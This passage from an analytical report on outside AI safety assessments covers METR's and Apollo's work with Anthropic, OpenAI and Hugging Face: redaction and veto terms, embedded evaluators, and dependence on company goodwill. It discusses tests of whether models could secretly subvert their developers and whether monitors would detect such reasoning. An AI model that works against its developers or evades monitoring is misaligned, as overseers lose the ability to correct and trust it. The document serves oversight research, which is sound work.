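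| Redaction | Hugging Face incident | Direct quotation limited to 30 extracts of reasoning, and some figures removed | No |
| Redaction | Anthropic's research speed | Most of the most informative evidence | No |
| Time | Hugging Face incident | Six days on site, and some early analyses not repeated on the fuller data | Partly |
| Dependence on goodwill | Four companies | Silent exit, and some unflattering claims dropped | No |
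| Dependence on goodwill | Hugging Face incident | Fear of discouraging future invitations affected the editing | No |
| Dependence on goodwill | Anthropic's research speed | Criticism of redactions could cost METR future access | No |
| Immature evaluation science | Hugging Face incident | Unreliable AI analysts | No |
| Immature evaluation science | February risk report | Staff surveys give poorly calibrated answers | No |
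| Immature evaluation science | Anthropic's research speed | Benchmarks close to their maximum, wide estimates, and an uncertain link to real-world ability | No |

Better processes would have removed four of these 19 limits and reduced two more. Twelve had other causes, and the cause of the remaining one, the dropped check, is unknown. Splitting or merging rows would change the count, and the rows aren't equally important. Even so, the table is evidence against the view that process maturity is usually the tightest limit on outside assessments.

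However, all but one of the record problems come from the Hugging Face investigation, the only one of these assessments that tried to reconstruct past events from raw logs. This fits the middle thesis, that immaturity mainly rules out conclusions about history and coverage. In the other assessments, METR worked mostly from models, interviews, reports and summary data, so it had less chance to check whether the underlying logs were complete. Restricted access may therefore be hiding record problems that assessors will discover only when companies give them more access.

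### Redaction and veto rights

METR saw the evidence that Anthropic later redacted and could still reach a conclusion, but the redactions stopped other people from checking that conclusion. Financial auditors also leave some evidence unpublished, but they follow common standards, and in the United States the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board inspects their work. No equivalent body inspects METR's work, so the terms of publication matter more.

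| Assessment | What the company could do | What METR or Apollo could tell readers |
|---|---|---|
| Four companies | Leave silently or redact private information, but not veto the report | Whether redactions mattered to the conclusions |
| Hugging Face incident | Redact any private information | The scope and terms, and whether it removed anything important that they couldn't agree how to describe |
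| October review of Anthropic | Veto the review or redact any part | That Anthropic made no redactions |
| Anthropic's research speed | Redact any private information | That redactions occurred, and whether findings depended on the missing evidence |
| Apollo's work at OpenAI, agreed in November 2026 | Request redaction of confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable | How redactions affect the conclusions and readers' ability to assess them |

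These terms are mostly better for readers than a veto, because readers who know that important evidence is missing can at least lower their confidence. But a company can still remove the evidence behind an unfavourable finding by calling it confidential, and readers have to trust the assessor to object if the company's real reason is to avoid embarrassment.

### The case for embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Apollo Research argued that evaluators need to work inside AI companies to catch risks that arise before release. METR's experience at OpenAI supports this argument. Its team had to return twice, partly because it learned how OpenAI had selected the data only after starting work. An evaluator already working there could have known which logs existed, and might have asked for a copy of the message board before OpenAI erased it.

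OpenAI signed agreements with the assessors Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on November 16. Mowshowitz quotes the terms. METR will look for misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that the company's own tests may have missed. METR can choose its priorities within that run and will have access to relevant checkpoints, monitoring records, and records of the model's attempts at tasks. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training.

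Apollo will have six people working within OpenAI for four months to assess four claims about whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions. The right-hand column below is an inference about what the assessors will need.

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Training did not encourage subversion | Training data, and records of what staff changed during training |
| Strong tests do not bring out subversion | The models themselves, and enough time to test them |
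| Models have not attempted subversion during internal use | A complete list of internal uses, with logs |
| Reasoning behind subversion would be detectable | The models and the monitoring systems |

Apollo can test the second and fourth claims fairly directly, but testing the first and third depends on OpenAI's records. In the first stage, OpenAI will provide "selected" models and checkpoints and "relevant" training data. If OpenAI selects this material, Apollo will need a way to check what is missing, as METR's team did with its sample of 100 messages.

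Written records matter even more because the terms bar Apollo from publishing information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer says that nobody logged a certain group of agents in October, but no document supports this and OpenAI declines to confirm it. Apollo can't publish the statement, though it can report that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions. Interviews are normally one of the best ways to make up for poor records, so this rule weakens the argument that immature processes only slow an audit down.

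### Does this amount to employee-level access?

Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues that they don't fulfil a pledge by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Anthropic had pledged to give embedded evaluators the same access as employees, and on September 12 Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. The November agreements instead offer "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each evaluation needs. OpenAI presented the agreements as meeting its commitments under the White House Accord and didn't mention Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz adds that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable.

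The difference matters most for problems nobody thought to include in the agreement. An employee may read about an unmonitored experiment in an internal message, or overhear a colleague at lunch complaining about missing logs. An assessor whose access is limited to one training run is less likely to learn about a problem in another, and better records within the agreed scope wouldn't change that.

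Companies have reason to be cautious about giving outside groups deep access, because each group that has it is another possible route for attackers. METR disclosed two security incidents of its own in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, though METR believes they didn't obtain sensitive information. The agreements also cover only a first phase, so OpenAI may still extend the access.

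### Evaluators who need the companies

METR does not depend on AI companies for money, but it accepts free use of their models. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that donations fund it and that it accepts no payment for its work. In August 2026 it announced about $71 million in new donor commitments. The free use of models was worth about $400,000 during the six days at OpenAI.

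METR depends on the companies for access. One reader of the four-company report commented that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation." In the Hugging Face report, METR wrote that it knew its work might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents, and that this affected its decisions about drafting and redaction.

Personal ties can cause similar problems. During METR's study of Anthropic's research speed, one team member disclosed having discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. Goodfire's position is more delicate. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire refused. He thinks Goodfire's assessment looks much like contract work because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers.

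METR has publicly criticized Anthropic despite depending on the developers it assesses. In May, it said that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate. In November, it said that the company might have crossed its own warning threshold and had redacted most of the best evidence. METR stands by its conclusions in both the four-company report and the Hugging Face investigation. But readers see only the criticisms METR chose to publish, so these examples can't show how many others it dropped or softened.

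Financial auditors also depend on the companies they examine, which usually pay them. But the law requires listed companies to have an audit, so a company that dismisses its auditor must hire another. An AI developer that dislikes METR's conclusions can decline to take part in its next voluntary assessment.
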